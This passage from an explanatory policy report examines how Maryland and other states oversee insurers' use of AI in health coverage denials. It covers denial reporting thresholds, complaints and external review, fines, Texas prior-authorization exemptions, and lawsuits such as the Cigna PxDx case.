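Maryland does not appear to have published any totals for AI use. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Appeals and Grievances Power BI Dashboard* lets the public compare denials by insurer, year and service, but none of its eight listed views covers AI. In July 2026, Kwei spoke about AI to a state workgroup on rising denials but gave no count. In September, the Maryland Hospital Association was still asking whether AI was contributing to the rise.

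The latest detailed figures predate the AI question. Insurers issued 111,426 adverse decisions in 2024, up 2.1 percent from 2023, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Health Care Appeals & Grievance Law 2024 Report* (2025). Patients or their doctors challenged about 10 percent of them, and insurers fully reversed 49.9 percent of those they reconsidered. The plans in these reports cover only about 17 percent of Marylanders under 65, down from 43 percent in 1998.

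Regulators also need to check insurers' reports. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Health Insurance Carrier Appeals and Grievances Process* (2025) uses the same quarterly data, which the office had not verified. Several companies reported no members and no claims, and the office could not tell whether they had none or had failed to report them. If the state cannot be sure of such simple numbers, it can hardly accept a count of AI-assisted denials without examining some of the files.

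Maryland regulators can at least use the reports to decide which denials to examine. If an insurer's denials of one type of service grow by 10 percent in a year or 25 percent in three years, the insurer must describe the known reasons and what it did to find them. Across the state, denials of mental health services rose from 652 in 2023 to 1,627 in 2024. An insurer with an increase like that would now have to explain it, and a new AI tool might be one of the reasons.

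The thresholds are imperfect because they apply to the number of denials, not the denial rate. An insurer that gained many members might exceed them without becoming stricter. Another could let its denials grow by 7 percent a year, nearly doubling in ten years, without ever having to explain the increase.

The commissioner may use the quarterly reports as grounds for a full examination. The Maryland General Assembly's *Emergency Room Services and Post–Acute Care* (2026) also lets the commissioner examine an insurer that shows a pattern of denying emergency department care. The insurer must hand over all related documents, including those held by companies that review care on its behalf. The commissioner can have independent reviewers check the denials at the insurer's expense. Their review is a better test of whether denials were wrong than a count of how many involved AI.

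### Complaints and external review

Regulators in every state with these laws can also learn from complaints, which bring individual files to their attention. In Maryland, a patient who has lost an internal appeal can complain to the insurance administration, and the insurer normally has seven working days to supply the medical records and either defend or change its decision. The administration can then send the case to an independent specialist. It received 1,145 complaints in 2024, about one for every 100 denials, so it sees few of the denial files.

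Pennsylvania opened its own external review program in January 2024. Before then, patients could use only a federal process that may have been slower and harder to navigate. Chatlani reported that the state overturned half of the 517 denials it reviewed in the first year, and insurers had to cover the care.

External reviewers decide whether the patient needed the care, not whether the insurer followed the rules on AI. A patient could win coverage for a spinal fusion without anyone discovering that software alone had issued the denial. If the operation was unnecessary, the reviewer would uphold the denial even if it had been made illegally. Regulators could detect many of these violations by asking insurers, for each complaint, for a log of who opened the file, when, and what the software had recommended.

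Maryland's HB 795 would have required a person to review internal appeals of denials made using AI, and would have added reporting duties for insurers. Its sponsor withdrew the bill on 23 February 2026, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026).

### Fines

Judging by news coverage up to early December 2026, no state has fined an insurer or published a finding against one under these AI laws. This is weak evidence of whether insurers comply, because several of the laws are only months old and those in Colorado, Georgia and Utah do not yet apply. But California's law has applied for nearly two years, long enough for an investigation to have produced a result.

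Recent fines that appear unrelated to AI denials give an idea of how large penalties could be. Florida fined 12 pharmacy benefit managers a total of $12.6 million over about a year, an average of just over $1 million each, after examining their conduct, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida OIR Fines PBMs $12.6 Million After Market Conduct Exams* (2026). In Washington, a recent round of fines against insurers, agencies and sales agents totaled $495,200, according to Insurance Journal's *Washington Commissioner Fines Insurers, Producers $495,200* (2026).

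From January 2027, California can fine insurers up to $20,000 per violation if they fail to fix problems found in a state examination (Alin, 2026, *California Insurance Law Holds Insurers Accountable for Exam Violations*). It isn't clear how much this will affect health coverage, because a separate agency oversees most health plans there.

Chatlani writes that large insurers can easily pay state fines. A fine of $1 million would barely matter to CVS, which valued one year's denials of inpatient admissions at $2.5 billion. Other consequences, such as losing the certificate to review care in Georgia, may matter more to an insurer.

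Supporters of state action reply that regulators can do more if they have direct access to information about denials. Kaye Pestaina of KFF cites Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania as states that have expanded such access, which lets regulators overturn decisions and could help them enforce the rules. Pennsylvania's results show that this changed the outcome for some patients, but not whether insurers there now make fewer wrongful denials or whether software played a part in the denials the state overturned.

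An older Texas law shows why states need data on whether insurers apply a rule. Since 2021, the state has exempted doctors from prior authorization for services for which insurers approve at least 90 percent of their requests. By the end of 2023, only 3 percent of Texas physicians had qualified, according to the Texas Medical Association. The association then asked lawmakers to make insurers report how many exemptions they granted and refused. The Maryland Hospital Association (2026) similarly wants state agencies to use denial data to identify insurers with unusual denials and change the rules, instead of collecting it only for reports.

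### Private lawsuits

Patients who sue can sometimes learn more than a regulator would from a form, because a court can order an insurer to produce internal documents and make its employees testify. The PxDx suit in California, for example, led Cigna to admit how it had used the system. Every state bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and KFF notes that some let consumers, as well as the state attorney general, sue under those bans.

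Lawsuits are slow, however. The PxDx case will be more than four years old by its trial date. Much of what lawsuits uncover may also remain confidential, especially if the parties settle. And patients must suspect that software was involved before they can sue over it. Cigna's patients filed their case four months after journalists described PxDx, which they would not have learned about from an ordinary denial letter.
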